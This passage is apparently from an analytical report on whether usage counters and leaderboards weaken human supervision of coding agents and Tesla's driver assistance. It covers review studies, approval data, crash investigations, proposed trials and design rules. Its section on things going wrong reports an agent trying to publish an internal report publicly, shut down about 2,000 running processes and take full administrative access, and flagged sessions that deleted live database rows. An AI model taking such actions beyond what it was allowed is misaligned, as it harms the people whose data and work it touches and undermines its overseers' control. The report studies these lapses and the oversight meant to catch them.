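The total number of faults can also grow while the fault rate stays steady. If one change in 100 goes wrong and a company merges three times as many changes, its customers meet three times as many faults. At this company, reversals per developer rose about 1.4-fold even as reversals fell as a share of all changes.

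### Tokens and commits at JetBrains

A target for merged pull requests at least counts finished work. Token leaderboards, like the one at Meta, count token use, which is further removed from finished work. To measure how far, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, linked five weeks of token use to the commits (saved sets of code changes) of 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools.

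In a week when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits. Similarly, an engineer who used twice as many tokens as another made about 8% more commits. The researchers also sorted the weeks into five groups by number of commits. Within a group, engineers used 39 to 240 times as many tokens in a week at the 90th percentile of token use as in one at the 10th, depending on the group.

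Token use depended mostly on the person, and the same engineers tended to be the heaviest users throughout the five weeks. Engineers also used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits in weeks when they worked with a newly released model, so an engineer could climb a leaderboard just by switching to one.

Many of the tokens that led to no commit may still have been useful. In 89% of their evaluations of a coding agent, technical employees reported having used it that week for something besides coding, such as research or planning. The researchers estimate that up to two-fifths of token use did not vary with the week's commits, but the token count does not show whether tokens went to a prototype that informed a design or to an answer that somebody threw away.

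JetBrains had set no spending target, so people padding their usage to reach one cannot explain the weak link between tokens and output. The study therefore also did not test how a leaderboard affects people. If the link were causal, a target that doubled everybody's spending would produce about 10% more commits.

The study did not measure how well anyone supervised an agent, but a company survey suggests that unchecked work takes up colleagues' time. Of the 299 employees who answered the question, 55% had handled material from colleagues that they suspected AI had written, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. Team leads reported this more often than other employees.

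### What reviewers say about the pressure

Records of comments and approvals do not show why a reviewer was brief. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. The last two columns of the table show how many said a problem had become more or less common since colleagues began writing code with AI.

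| Problem | Happens at least half the time | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The author could not explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| Someone merged a change I had wanted to review | 15% | 19% | 14% |

The differences in the first four rows are statistically clear, while the last could be due to chance.

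Some of the pressure came from colleagues waiting for their code. "They want an approval, they don't want a review," one interviewee said. Some came from output measures, such as merging three pull requests a week, which interviewees thought might be given more weight in performance reviews. They connected this kind of pressure with shallow or skipped reviews. This is the closest these studies come to direct testimony that a workplace metric weakens supervision, though it comes from a few people describing their own experience.

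Developers who used AI to review code had no less trouble keeping up with the volume of reviews than those who didn't, perhaps because people with the most to review are most likely to seek help. Of those who used AI, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse. 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards larger questions, such as whether a change was well designed and what it was for. So some reviewers may comment less because software now catches the small mistakes.

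The survey measured opinions, not missed bugs, and only about 9% of the people invited gave usable answers. Developers annoyed by the large amount of code may have been more willing to reply.

### Approvals and interruptions with experience

Reviewers might also relax simply because they get used to an agent. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this in public GitHub projects from January to July 2025. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Inline comments fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

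Reviewers in the same projects did not become more lenient towards code written by people, so the change came from the agents or from reviewers' experience with them. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation, because reviewers who came to approve more also came to comment less. But better code would have the same effect, since reviewers comment less when they find fewer problems. The agents received updates during those months, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports the same trend but uses the same data, so it adds little independent support.

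Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found the opposite trend. In their sample of public projects, the share of merged agent pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to around 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for code written by people. Both findings can be true, because the periods they cover barely overlap and people may be reviewing more changes but each one less thoroughly.

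The result also depends on whether the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer. In 40.1% of agent pull requests, that developer was the only person who examined the code. Independent review is more common for agents' code than for human code if the developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less common if the developer counts as the author.

People also supervise the agent while it is working. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different levels of experience. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The paper also measured how often users interrupted a turn, which is the work the agent does before it stops or the user stops it. Experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people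 who had used the agent about ten times, so their greater use of automatic approval may not reflect complacency.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users supervise. Beginners approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. That would be better supervision, because experienced users would focus their attention where problems are more likely.

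But the rise in interruptions overstates the improvement. Beginners can stop a bad step by refusing permission, but users with automatic approval have to interrupt, so some interruptions just replace refusals. People also interrupt for other reasons. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent in about 3% of turns. People who dislike working this way may also have quit before reaching 750 sessions.

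A second set of figures from Anthropic suggests that users choose what to check closely rather than approving everything. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to run a command or make an edit but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes. A plan gives the user more to judge than a single command, and a mistake in it can spoil all the work that follows.

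The 97% approval rate is harder to interpret because it could come from a perfect supervisor, if 97 requests in 100 are harmless, or from someone who never reads them. Anthropic suspects that many users approve requests by reflex, and paid testers in its own trial caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among the requests. The company had a reason to publish these figures, since it was replacing the requests with an automatic check.

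In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how they review an agent's code and approve its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, such as letting the agent use the internet or run a destructive command. Among less careful reviewers the figure was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Approving actions without looking closely matters even when the code is carefully reviewed, because an action such as deleting data may leave no trace in the code.

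The survey also weakens Anthropic's account of experienced users. Developers who gave their agents more freedom did not make up for it by checking requests more closely or adding safeguards. Still, 57% of all respondents said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), while 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky command. The answers are self-reported, and the sample, recruited partly through LinkedIn, does not represent developers in general.

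This evidence shows how people supervise as they use agents more, but none of it concerns usage counters. It also suggests that a fall in step-by-step approvals doesn't necessarily mean people are supervising less.

### When something goes wrong

Before blaming an outage on weak supervision of an AI-written change, investigators would have to show that the change caused the outage, that a careful reviewer would have caught the fault, and that the actual reviewer was less careful than usual. To blame a usage target, they would also have to show that the target contributed to the lapse, because reviewers also miss faults when AI use isn't measured. He and colleagues had no outage records, so their study cannot show whether outages became more common.

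In May and June 2026, Anthropic used a model to grade the harm its agent did in sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions in which people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check.

Manual approval evidently did not prevent all serious harm. Approving by hand may not have caused the difference, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not mean that 6.3% of all manual sessions end badly.

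The company also describes three actions that the automatic check stopped inside Anthropic. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of running software, which would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the third, it needed to set up read-only access to billing records and chose a role with full administrative control. The immediate cause each time was the agent's choice of action, and Anthropic does not link any of the three actions to a usage target or a hurried reviewer.

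### Two readings of a flat revert rate

At the company with the order to double output, people commented on a much smaller share of changes, and the rate of reversals did not rise. One explanation is that much of the human review was redundant. Comments often concern style or clarity, and without those, customers would not see more bugs. Automated reviewers may also have caught what people used to catch.

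Even useful review could have shrunk this much without a visible effect. Suppose that a review with written comments catches half of the serious faults in a change and a silent approval catches none. When commented reviews fall from 39% of changes to 21%, the share of serious faults that escape human review rises from 80.5% to 89.5%, an increase of about 11%. If an automated reviewer's coverage rises from 19% of changes to 84% over the same period, it would need to catch only about 15% of the remaining faults in the changes it reads to cancel that increase.

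The other explanation is that the damage has not shown yet. A company reverses a change only after someone notices a problem, and a security hole or a design that makes later work harder can go unnoticed for a long time. If faults came to light at a steady rate and took a year on average to do so, only 22% would appear within three months and 4% within two weeks. Much of the company's AI-written code was only a few months old when the study ended in April 2026, and the check on later fixes covered just two weeks.

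Review also helps people understand the code they will have to repair. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% said reviewing felt less like a chance to mentor the author, and 19% disagreed. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or harder to maintain over time. Neither change would quickly raise the number of reversals, but both could make the next serious fault slower to find and fix.

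He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, which fits both explanations. Later records from the same company could help show which is right. If review was redundant, changes merged in early 2026 should need no more repairs after two years than changes from 2024 did at the same age. If the loss of quality was only delayed, the 2026 changes should need more repairs, especially in code that no person reviewed.

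## What crash records show and what test would settle the question

Serious car crashes come to light much faster than bad code, but nobody can tell from US crash records whether a streak counter makes supervision worse. Tesla publishes crash rates, carmakers must report certain crashes to the government, and federal agencies investigate some of them. The investigations contain strong evidence that some drivers supervise badly, but they concern automation in general.

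### Crash reports without mileage

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, collects crash reports under its Standing General Order. Carmakers must report a fatal crash if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of impact, and they report many less serious crashes too. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reported 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, the most in any month until then. Four were fatal. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added three more in November.

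The reports can reveal the use of automation that police and news accounts don't mention. On 22 August 2026, a Tesla crossed the grass median of a New Jersey highway and hit an oncoming SUV, killing its driver, Phillip Eastman. Police said the Tesla's driver lost control, and news coverage did not mention driver assistance. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) matched the crash to a report in which Tesla had marked the system "Verified Engaged" and redacted other details.

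A driver-assistance system can be on during a crash that the driver caused by intervening. In June 2026 a Model 3 struck a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. Early accounts said the car was using driver assistance, and NHTSA opened a special investigation, one of nearly 50 involving Teslas since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, then found that the driver had pressed the accelerator to full speed. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reported the finding, and Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, described it as an override.

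The NTSB has also documented drivers who failed to intervene. In its 2020 report on a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, the agency blamed Autopilot's limits and the driver's overreliance on the system, and concluded that a phone game had probably distracted him.

Monthly crash totals also rise when more people use the system. Tesla's count of active subscriptions grew by 58% between the end of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, so crashes could have grown by 58% without any change in the risk per mile. July's record came two months after the live mileage count appeared, but nobody outside Tesla can tell whether the record reflects a higher risk per mile or more miles driven, because NHTSA does not require carmakers to report how far customers drive with the system on. Two senators complained about this in a letter that Senator Markey's office (2026) published.

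### What investigators learned from Autopilot crashes

The most detailed public evidence on poor supervision comes from NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, which began in 2021 and ended in April 2024, two years before Tesla introduced its streaks. The agency examined 956 crashes and set aside 489 because it lacked data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was unrelated to the suspected defect. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three types.

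| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road, and left the road | 145 |
| The driver switched off the automatic steering by accident, and the car left the road | 111 |

At least 13 of the crashes were fatal, and misuse that Tesla could have foreseen apparently played a part in them.

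NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 109 frontal crashes with enough data to estimate how long drivers had to react. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact in 59 of them, and for over ten seconds in 19 of those 59. In 82% of the 135 crashes where the agency could examine the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

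These figures come only from crashes, so they cannot show how common inattention was. Drivers who noticed the same hazard and braked in time are not in the data. Braking records also cannot distinguish inattention from hesitation. A driver reading a message would have braked late, and so would a driver who saw a truck pull out but expected the automation to stop the car.

NHTSA said the way Tesla's Autopilot handled manual steering "can discourage drivers' involvement in the driving task". Autopilot resisted manual steering, and turning the wheel hard enough to overcome the resistance switched automatic steering off. Rival systems let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. Chuck Cook's argument about the mileage count is similar, since that design also penalizes small corrections. However, NHTSA inferred the effect from the design and did not measure whether drivers steered less.

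NHTSA concluded that weak checks on attention and a capable system had produced a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. By then, Tesla had recalled about two million cars. NHTSA opened a follow-up into whether the recall had worked on the same day it closed the case. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the fix, and notes that owners had to opt in to part of it and could easily reverse it. Reuters (2026) reported that the follow-up was still active in May 2026.

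### The open investigations of Full Self-Driving

NHTSA has also opened two investigations into mistakes by Full Self-Driving itself. One concerns fog, dust and sun glare. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system gave no warning that poor visibility was impairing its cameras until immediately before impact. NHTSA moved the investigation to a more advanced stage in March 2026, and it now covers 3.2 million cars.

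The other investigation, which the agency opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations such as running red lights and turning into oncoming lanes. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents among about 2.9 million cars, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since acted to fix the problem. *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) contains NHTSA's detailed questions to Tesla about the violations.

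In September 2026, Shepardson mentioned no outcome for either case. In May, Reuters had counted four active investigations of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. In July, the agency closed a 2022 inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it found little evidence that the braking was hazardous, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

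In the traffic violation cases, NHTSA wants to know whether drivers had enough time to respond. If a car swerves into an oncoming lane without warning, an attentive driver with no streak to protect may be no more able to prevent a crash than an inattentive one. Such a crash shows the limits of supervision as a safeguard rather than a lapse by the driver.

NHTSA may soon obtain some of the missing mileage data. On 2 July, it sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asking how many miles Teslas had covered each month since July 2024 in each driving mode. Because that period includes months before and after the mileage count's launch, the agency could use the figures to work out whether crashes per supervised mile rose after May 2026, but not why.

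### The dispute over Tesla's safety figures

Tesla's figures do include mileage. The company compares its cars with the average American vehicle in its seven-times claim (formerly ten-times), and critics object mainly to how it calculates that average.

Tesla counts crashes of its own cars only when an airbag or similar restraint deploys, but it bases the national average on a federal survey of crashes after which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Many of those crashes are too mild to set off an airbag, so the comparison overstates how often the average driver has a serious crash. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, counted only airbag crashes on both sides at Reuters' request, the tenfold advantage shrank to about threefold. That figure combined Full Self-Driving with Autopilot, which people used mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer. Tesla has since left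 Autopilot out, but Reuters found that the seven-times claim still compares airbag crashes with crashes that required towing.

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for all vehicles in the US, and newer cars of every make have more safety features. Reuters had 11 traffic-safety researchers review Tesla's method, and ten of them called the statistics misleading marketing.

Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions. In its published method, Tesla defends the towing survey as the federal source whose crashes are closest in severity to its own major collisions. It considers the main alternative too broad because 71.7% of that database's crashes involved only property damage. This explains why Tesla chose the survey but not why it counted every crash in it. The survey records which crashes set off airbags, so Tesla could have counted only those.

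Benedetti's correction does not affect Tesla's comparison with its own manually driven cars, because that comparison uses the same definition of a crash for both groups. Other objections do affect it, including one about the mix of roads. In the ten months of data that Tesla prepared for European regulators, 63% of supervised miles were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles in cars with active safety features. The supervised cars had 61% fewer major collisions per mile across all roads, but 48% fewer when both groups are compared on the same mix of roads.

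Owners also choose when to use the system. For that choice alone to explain the remaining 48%, they would have to use it on miles about half as risky as their other miles on the same type of road. That would be a large bias, but drivers' choices may not be its only source, because the supervised miles were all in cars with Tesla's newer computer, while the manual miles came from a much wider range of cars.

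Tesla's five-second limit for counting a crash as supervised is also much shorter than the 30 seconds in NHTSA's reporting rule. If a driver grabs the wheel in an emergency and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla counts it as a manual crash. Tesla's rates imply about 380 supervised collisions and 12,700 manual ones, so a few such cases could matter. Moving 50 from manual to supervised would raise the supervised rate by 13% and lower the manual rate by only 0.4%.

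In its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA found severe crashes missing from Tesla's data because the car had no phone signal or the impact had damaged its antenna. This would distort the comparison between supervised and manual Teslas only if it happened more often in one group.

Democratic senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal repeated most of these criticisms in a letter to NHTSA on 16 June 2026. They asked the agency whether it had checked Tesla's claims and why it let the company redact its crash reports. They also wanted carmakers to report miles driven, road types and the methods behind any public safety claim. NHTSA has described its crash reports as an early warning of defects and does not intend them for comparing safety records. Kirkham reported for Reuters that the agency was reviewing the letter and that Tesla did not comment.

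A bill Senator Markey introduced in January would make companies report the miles their autonomous vehicles drive, according to a press release from his office (2026). The bill might not apply to cars that need a supervising driver.

### Why the records cannot isolate a counter

Better mileage data would settle part of the argument about Tesla's safety claims, but the effect of the live counter would still be hard to isolate. Tesla introduced the counter with a new version of its software, which may also have changed how the car drives, and it tightened driver monitoring over the summer. Any change in crashes per mile over those months could come from the software, the monitoring or new users instead of the counter.

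Comparing drivers with long and short streaks would not help either. Drivers who rarely take over build up long streaks, whether or not they care about the number. They would also take over late in a car with no display.

The July build that temporarily turned off some Tesla owners' streaks also returned their cars to version 14.2. It therefore changed the driving software as well as the display, whereas GitHub removed only its counters.

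None of the studies described earlier tested the effect of streaks on people supervising a machine. A direct study may still exist, especially an unpublished one by Tesla, which can see how each owner drives and what is on the screen. For now, the closest evidence is the slower braking of the CoastMaster players.

### A trial with hidden streaks

Tesla could run the missing test on owners with the same car computer and software version. A randomly chosen half would see the live mileage count, their longest streak and the badges, and the other half would see none of these. The day streak and the driver monitoring would stay the same for everyone. Random assignment would balance the groups for driver carefulness and commute difficulty, so any difference too large to be due to chance would have to come from the display.

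The trial should include both existing owners and new subscribers who have never seen a count. Existing owners might keep up a streak after the display disappears, as some GitHub developers did.

Researchers would then compare three things:

- **Gaze.** The cabin camera could record how much of the time drivers look at the road, on similar roads and after similar amounts of use. If the count draws glances to the screen, this would show up here too.
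- **Delay before takeover.** Reviewers would watch recordings from the cars without knowing which group each driver was in, and mark when a problem first became visible. The delay runs from that moment until the driver brakes or steers.
- **Takeovers in ambiguous situations.** Researchers would define these by what the car and the traffic do, such as when the car drifts towards the edge of its lane, and count how often drivers step in.

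The average takeover delay could mislead if researchers included only the takeovers that happened. The count might make some drivers wait two seconds and others not take over at all, and the average would leave out the second group, who reacted most strongly to the count. Researchers should include every situation and treat a driver who never took over as having waited at least until the situation ended.

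Fewer takeovers would not always mean worse supervision, because the count might discourage only needless ones. Outside reviewers could use Tesla's simulations of interventions to judge which takeovers were necessary.

Tesla could test whether longer streaks cause longer delays by randomly splitting drivers into two groups as they reach 900 miles. Half would keep seeing their streak count, and the other half would stop seeing it. Both groups would have reached 900 miles under the same conditions, which avoids comparing naturally long and short streaks.

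Another group could see a total of supervised miles that does not reset after a takeover. If these drivers used the system more than drivers who saw no count but took over just as promptly, any delay in the streak group would come from the threat of losing the streak.

### Why crashes are too rare

The size of the trial depends on what it measures. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance of finding an effect when none exists (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of finding a real effect of the size they are looking for (80% power). To achieve both, the true effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error, the typical size of the random variation in the result. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for significance and 0.84 for power.

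Suppose the count raises the crash rate by 20%, and both groups drive the same number of supervised miles. For a total of *D* crashes, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates is about 2/√*D*. The trial therefore needs

*ln(1.2) = 2.8 × 2 / √D*

*D = (5.6 / 0.1823)² ≈ 940*

The trial would need to record about 510 crashes in the group with the count and 430 in the group without it. Tesla's supervised cars had about one major collision per five million miles, so the two groups would have to drive a combined 4.3 billion or so supervised miles. If each owner drives 6,000 of those miles a year, a one-year trial would need over 700,000 owners. A trial with 10,000 owners would see about 13 major collisions, far too few to detect the difference.

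Tesla might manage a trial of that size, but even Tesla could not run one large enough to detect smaller effects. A 2% rise could cancel the benefit of encouraging use if the system is only slightly safer than manual driving. Detecting that rise would take about 80,000 crashes, or roughly 400 billion miles, which is more than all the Teslas in North America would drive in ten years at their 2025 mileage.

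Takeovers are much more common than crashes. Suppose drivers' delays typically vary by one second around the average, and the count adds a fifth of a second. Each group then needs

*2 × (2.8 × 1 / 0.2)² ≈ 390 takeovers*

The equivalent sum for planted defects in code uses the share that reviewers catch. If reviewers normally catch 80% and a leaderboard reduces this to 70%, the number of defects each group needs is

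*(2.8 / 0.1)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 290*

The 0.1 is the difference between the two shares, and the terms in brackets measure how much the results vary by chance. Detecting a smaller difference requires many more defects, such as about 1,090 per group to tell 80% from 75%.

| Outcome | Difference to detect | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Major collisions | 20% higher rate | 940 in total |
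| Delay before takeover | 0.2 seconds, if delays vary by 1 second | 390 takeovers per group |
| Takeovers in ambiguous situations | 9% of situations instead of 12% | 1,630 situations per group |
| Planted defects caught | 70% instead of 80% | 290 defects per group |

All of these figures assume that each result is independent of the others. Ten takeovers by one driver tell researchers less than one takeover by each of ten drivers, because a cautious person tends to be cautious every time. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the required number by

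*1 + (m − 1) × ρ*

where *m* is the number of results from each person and *ρ* is how strongly one person's results resemble each other, from 0 to 1. If each reviewer sees six planted defects and *ρ* is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5. Each group would then need 435 defects and about 73 reviewers. Using the same bug again and again would cause a similar problem, because it may simply be easy or hard to spot.

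### Running the test on code reviewers

A software company could randomly choose which teams see a token leaderboard. It should assign whole teams rather than individuals, because developers who can't see the ranking may hear about it from teammates who can. If one in every 50 pull requests contained a planted defect, and each group had 73 reviewers reading ten pull requests a day, each group would review 435 planted defects in about six weeks.

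As with the airport screeners, the company should also count false alarms, which here are sound changes that reviewers reject.

A leaderboard may also lead to more code to review, and the heavier load alone could lower detection, as may have happened at the company that He and colleagues studied. To separate the two causes, the employer could give another randomly chosen group of teams the extra reviews without the leaderboard. If detection fell just as much in that group, the extra reviews would be enough to explain the decline.

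### Ethical limits

Researchers should not make a car drift towards a cyclist to test whether its driver is paying attention, because other people on the road have not agreed to take part. A trial on public roads would therefore have to rely on mistakes that the system makes anyway. Researchers could plant more serious faults in a simulator or on a closed track, but drivers may be more alert there and care less about a streak they have had for only an hour.

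Drivers should consent to the use of their cabin recordings and know that their display may differ from other people's. Telling them the trial is about late takeovers could change how they drive, so researchers might explain the exact purpose afterwards. An independent panel should check the results as they come in and end the trial if dangerous incidents are clearly more common in one group. Hiding the count would also carry some risk if it made people use the system less and supervised driving is safer than manual driving, which is another reason to record all of the participants' crashes.

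Planted bugs are easier to control, as long as software blocks them from reaching customers. Reviewers should know that some changes contain planted bugs, and managers should not judge anyone's performance on six results.

### What each result would mean

| Result | View it favours |
|---|---|
| Drivers with a count watch the road as much as the others but take over later or miss more necessary takeovers | Rewards weaken supervision by making drivers hesitate |
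| Drivers with a count use the system more and watch the road less | Rewards weaken supervision through heavier use |
| Attention falls over several months by the same amount in both groups, and takeovers do not differ | Attention fades with or without a counter |
| Drivers with a count use the system more, supervise just as well and have fewer crashes over all their driving | Encouraging use is safe and useful |
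| Drivers who earn points for noticing hazards catch more real faults, without more needless takeovers | Products should reward attention |

Testing two of these views would take more than the basic trial. To test Tesla's argument, researchers would have to compare crashes over all miles, including manual ones, and they would face the same shortage of crashes. To test rewards for attention, researchers would need another group with a supervision counter, because hiding a streak shows only what happens when the reward is gone.

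More than one view could also be right. Attention might fade in both groups, and the drivers with a count might also hesitate more. Better monitoring and a different counter would then each fix part of the problem.

A trial that found no difference would not rule out harm. With 390 takeovers per group and no difference in average delay, the count could plausibly make drivers anywhere from 0.14 seconds faster to 0.14 seconds slower. A car at 60 miles an hour travels about 12 feet in 0.14 seconds. But an average slowdown of 0.14 seconds could also mean that one driver in five waits 0.7 seconds longer, or about 62 feet, while the others react as before.

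## Design rules for supervised products

Nobody has published a trial like that, but product teams and employers have to decide now whether to show people a streak or a ranking. Some changes are easy enough to make on weak evidence, while harder ones need stronger evidence.

### Do not reset a count when someone intervenes

In the earlier formula for the intervention threshold, someone who takes over loses the full value of a streak but loses nothing from a total that keeps rising. Tesla could replace its live count with lifetime supervised miles, or keep only the streak of days.

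Forgiving the first few resets would be only a partial fix. If an owner gets two forgiven resets a month and the car picks the wrong parking space once a week, the owner will have used both after two weeks and will then have the full streak to protect until the month ends.

The evidence for this rule is indirect. Experiments show that people protect streaks, but nobody has measured whether drivers delay takeovers to do so. Tesla would lose some publicity by following it, and enthusiasts would lose a number they enjoy. Drivers would also lose a rough guide to how far the car gets without help, though a map of their recent takeovers would be more informative.

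### Keep scores off the display while people supervise

A live count can draw drivers' eyes from the road and remind them what they could lose just as they decide whether to brake. The car could instead show the figures after parking. The reminders in the month-long Autopilot trial are moderate evidence that displays distract drivers, although a count is probably less distracting than those reminders. Hiding the count during the drive may do little to reduce hesitation, because a driver with a 900-mile streak still knows about it.

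This rule removes live feedback, which matters most to people who want to reward attention, because a game like *Spot'Em* works only during the drive. In coding tools, the rule means keeping rankings out of the window where developers approve edits, whereas Salesforce did the opposite with its desktop spending display.

### Make intervening and reporting effortless

Electrek confirmed that Tesla's compulsory takeover menu stays on screen even when the car is in Park. Fred Lambert values the reports and has seen Tesla fix some of the faults he reported, but he wants a dismiss button and a reasonable time limit. Tesla could go further by recording the takeover automatically and asking about it at the end of the trip, with a short clip to remind the driver what happened.

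Switching the system back on after a takeover should be easy too, because it adds to the effort of taking over. In a coding agent, rejecting an edit should take no more effort than approving it. If approval takes one keypress and rejection requires a written reason, the developer has a small incentive to approve.

The only evidence that the menu produces bad data comes from owners' accounts, and nobody has measured whether it delays takeovers. Tesla would collect fewer answers under this rule, but the remaining ones would probably be more accurate.

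### Do not tie prices or job evaluations to the share of work automated

A number that affects a premium or a promotion influences even people who would ignore confetti. Token counts are also a poor basis for judging anyone. Agarwal and colleagues recommend using them "at most for resource accounting". Everything they could measure about JetBrains engineers' work explained 38% of the differences in token use between people and 13% of the changes from week to week. Most of the tokens came from the software resending earlier parts of a session at every turn, so a long session has a high count even if it produces little code.

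This is good evidence that token use does not measure the value of someone's work. The evidence that evaluating people by token use weakens supervision is thinner and comes mainly from interviews with reviewers about output targets. An employer that follows the rule loses a quick way to push reluctant staff into trying an agent.

Insurance discounts are harder to write a rule for, because Tesla can argue that an insurer should charge less for safer miles. That argument is weakest for people who already use the system for nearly every trip. An insurer that wanted to encourage use could stop raising the discount once a customer used the system for half of their miles, and penalize forced disengagements more heavily, so heavy users would lose part of their discount.

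### Pair every usage figure with a measure of supervision

Showing a measure of supervision beside each usage figure would help readers tell a careful supervisor from a careless one. In a car, this could be how long the driver took to respond to attention warnings. In a software team, it could be the share of planted bugs that reviewers caught.

The evidence for scoring supervision varies with the setting. Airport screeners' scores on planted images predict how well they find real weapons. Gaze is a weaker measure, and a good gaze score could give false reassurance. Recording gaze also raises privacy concerns because insurers or opposing lawyers may want the data, so the car should store only what the summary needs.

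### Cap the work sent to each reviewer

At the company that tried to double its output, people commented on a smaller share of changes as each reviewer's load grew. Pull requests there also got larger, so a cap on reviewer load should count lines or hours instead of pull requests.

Capping the number of reviews per person would not have helped much by itself. For every 1,000 pull requests in early 2025, people reviewed 890. At the same load per reviewer, 1.5 times as many reviewers could have handled about 1,335 of the 3,100 pull requests in April 2026, or 43%. They actually reviewed 68%. If reviewers under the cap had commented as often per review as in early 2025, they would have commented on about 585 pull requests, fewer than the 650 they commented on without a cap. The main change would have been about 700 fewer silent approvals.

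The cap therefore has to limit what the agents send. When the reviewers' queue is full, the agent should wait, or the company should decide openly which low-risk changes can go through with automated review only. Waioting slows the work, and speed was the reason for buying the agent. There is fairly good evidence that review becomes less thorough as volume rises, but nobody has tested a cap, and the flat rate of reversals at this company suggests that some of the lost review may not have mattered. This rule addresses heavier use and would apply even if the company had no counters.

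### Test a counter before release and withdraw it if attention falls

The CoastMaster experiment suggests that even a game meant to reward careful driving may delay braking, so a supervision counter needs testing as much as a streak does. A company of Tesla's size could easily record enough takeovers for the randomized test described earlier.

The company should decide beforehand what result would make it withdraw the counter. It could, for example, remove the counter if drivers with it took over more than a tenth of a second later than drivers without it, or watched the road less on similar trips. It should also keep a small group of drivers without the counter after release, because a software update can change how often the car needs help, which could make a harmless display harmful.

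Testing would delay a release by weeks or months, and the company might find something it would have to disclose. The support for this rule is methodological and does not depend on whether streaks prove dangerous.

### Where the four views disagree

| Rule | Rewards weaken supervision | Encouraging use is safe | Attention fades anyway | Reward attention instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reset after an intervention | Accept | Accept, if some reward for use remains | Accept, but expect little effect | Accept |
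| No live scores | Accept | Mixed, because drivers lose feedback | Accept | Accept for use counters only |
| Effortless intervening and reporting | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| No link to price or evaluation | Accept | Reject | Accept, but expect little effect | Accept, unless the link is to attention |
| Usage paired with supervision | Accept | Accept, if it does not put people off | Accept | Accept |
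| Cap on review work | Accept | Reluctant, because it limits output | Accept | Accept |
| Test and withdraw | Accept | Accept, if the test counts crashes over all driving | Accept | Accept |

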